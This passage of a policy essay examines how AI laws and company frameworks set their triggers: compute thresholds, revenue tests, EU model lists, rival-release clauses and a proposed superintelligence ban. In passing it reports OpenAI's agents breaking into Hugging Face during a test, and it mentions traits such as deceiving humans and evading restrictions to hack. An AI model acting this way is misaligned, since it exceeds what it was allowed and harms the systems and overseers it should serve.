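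Some dangers also come from a company more than from any one model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before customers could use them. Whether a thief can steal a model's weights depends on the company's security, and a safety researcher who wants to report a concern needs protection whichever model it involves. Auditors already know how to check a company's spending, and under a rule based on spending, a start-up with one promising model wouldn't need a compliance department.

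SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue condition protects small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train an extremely capable model for its own use and have no revenue. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, if regulators could agree on which spending counts as AI research.

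Neither measure covers the small firm or lone expert who adapts a downloaded model. Company size works best as a test while only a few companies can build dangerous models, and it becomes weaker as models with downloadable weights catch up. It is still probably a better first filter than compute for duties such as security and whistleblower protection. Officials would still have to test a particular model to decide whether it needs safeguards.

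### Models on a list

Article 52 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, also requires the Commission to publish a list naming the general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

The Commission does not appear to have published any such list by early December 2026. No official source confirms an unsourced claim that one came out in May. The Commission's AI Office did send its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. But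 Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

A list like this is less likely to become outdated than a law that names the Heron 1. The Commission would add models because they met the general test, and the provider of an unlisted model would still have legal duties if the model met that test. The lack of a list mainly hurts outsiders, such as a hospital that can't look up whether the Commission considers a supplier's model risky, or researchers who can't check whether the Commission ever designates models below the compute line. If an eventual list included only models above 10²⁵ year after year, that would suggest the Commission wasn't using the second route to designation in practice.

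The United States has acted against an individual model without using a list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Such an order can be issued quickly and based closely on evidence about one system, but other developers learn very little from it about what would lead to the same treatment.

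No law seems to set its threshold by reference to a named model, for example by covering "any model at least as capable as GPT-4". Such a rule would have some appeal, since testers could run both models on the same tasks. But it would have to specify which version of GPT-4 to use, which tools to give it, since these affect its score, and how to compare the models if one is better at chemistry and the other at hacking.

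Officials do use named models for comparison in less formal ways. In 2025 CAISI measured DeepSeek's models against American ones such as GPT-5, though no legal duty depended on the results. The EU's code of practice lets a company do less testing if its new model is as safe as a "safe reference model" that has already been fully assessed. The code sets conditions for choosing the reference model but doesn't name one. This saves effort on minor updates, but after a series of models, each judged close enough to the last, the newest could be very different from the one that was fully assessed.

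### When a rival releases something similar

Some safety frameworks let a company use a competitor's model as a reference point for relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

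A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies contained a similar provision and also committed the company to press the US government for regulation if Anthropic ever lowered its safeguards this way. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get everything they want from a free model, a second company that refuses the same requests inconveniences honest users and protects hardly anyone. OpenAI's conditions are also stricter than a general appeal to competition, because the company would have to explain itself in public.

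But the condition about staying ahead of the rival still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50 per cent. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 per cent and still be ahead. A third company that then compared itself with OpenAI would have a much lower standard to meet than before. Preventing this is left to the other condition, about overall risk, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met.

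The clauses could also apply often. If models with downloadable weights keep trailing the leading models as closely as they have in hacking, almost every dangerous capability will eventually be available in a model without effective safeguards. A capability threshold would then mainly delay the danger, and a company's duties under it could shrink even though its own model stayed just as dangerous.

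### Traits that existing models already have

Drafters who avoid numbers can easily cover too much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, with almost the same capacity wording as Biden's order. The bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

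The bill goes further by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that these are any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

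Reason objected that these traits describe AI that people already use. It quoted the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers automation without any such qualifier.

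The trait about deception is even broader. It could cover Pluribus, a program that could only play poker, because it beat professional players in 2019 partly by bluffing, which is a way of deceiving humans. Biden's order had also mentioned deception, but only as a way to evade human control and only for models that posed a serious risk. The bill's list leaves out both limits, at least as its sponsors and critics describe it.

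The sponsors might reply that they intend to cover today's best models, since they want to pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules. That would be consistent for the leading laboratories' models, but it fits less well with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The wording also matters because the penalties for reckless or deliberate violations include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

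"Could lead to" is the weakest phrase because it sets no limit on time or effort. Using it is like regulating a block of steel because a machinist could make it into a gun. The word "easily" is at least an attempt to avoid this problem. The drafters could keep the traits and add levels to them, as OpenAI did for self-improvement, and could also require that a trait create a serious risk, as Biden did. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that repeatedly designs better AI. But the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so the drafters would still have to write that definition, which is the hardest part.

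### Who can change each trigger

Almost every trigger will need revision, so it matters who can revise it and in which direction.

| Trigger | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: 10²⁶ operations (revoked) | Commerce secretary | By setting new technical conditions |
| SB 53: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | California's legislature | By new law, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
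| FRONTIER Act (proposed): model and company thresholds | A Commerce Department official | By raising them |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | By a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block |
| EU AI Act: designated models | European Commission | By a decision on each model, with reassessment on request |
| Executive Order 14409: classified hacking tests | Director of the NSA | By changing the threshold, after consulting other officials |
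| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed): precursor traits | Congress | By new law, though a new department would write detailed rules |
| Rival-release clauses | The company | By its own decision |

To prepare for changes, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) brought together outside experts on classifying models, and one of the six resulting reports covers compute thresholds. Gupta and Reddie would go further and require the US Commerce Department to update its thresholds immediately whenever tests showed that a dangerous task had become possible on cheaper hardware. No government appears to have tied a legal threshold to test results in this way.

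Before changing a compute threshold, officials have to decide whether it should track a fixed level of dangerous ability or the most advanced models. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple. After three such years, a developer could match a model originally trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 3.7 × 10²⁴, while the largest training runs would have grown to 2.7 × 10²⁷. Officials would have to cut the threshold to a twenty-seventh of its original level to keep covering the same dangerous ability, or raise it 27-fold to keep covering only the few most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, which would spare smaller companies from regulation but would also let models with the same dangerous abilities as those originally covered drop out of the law.
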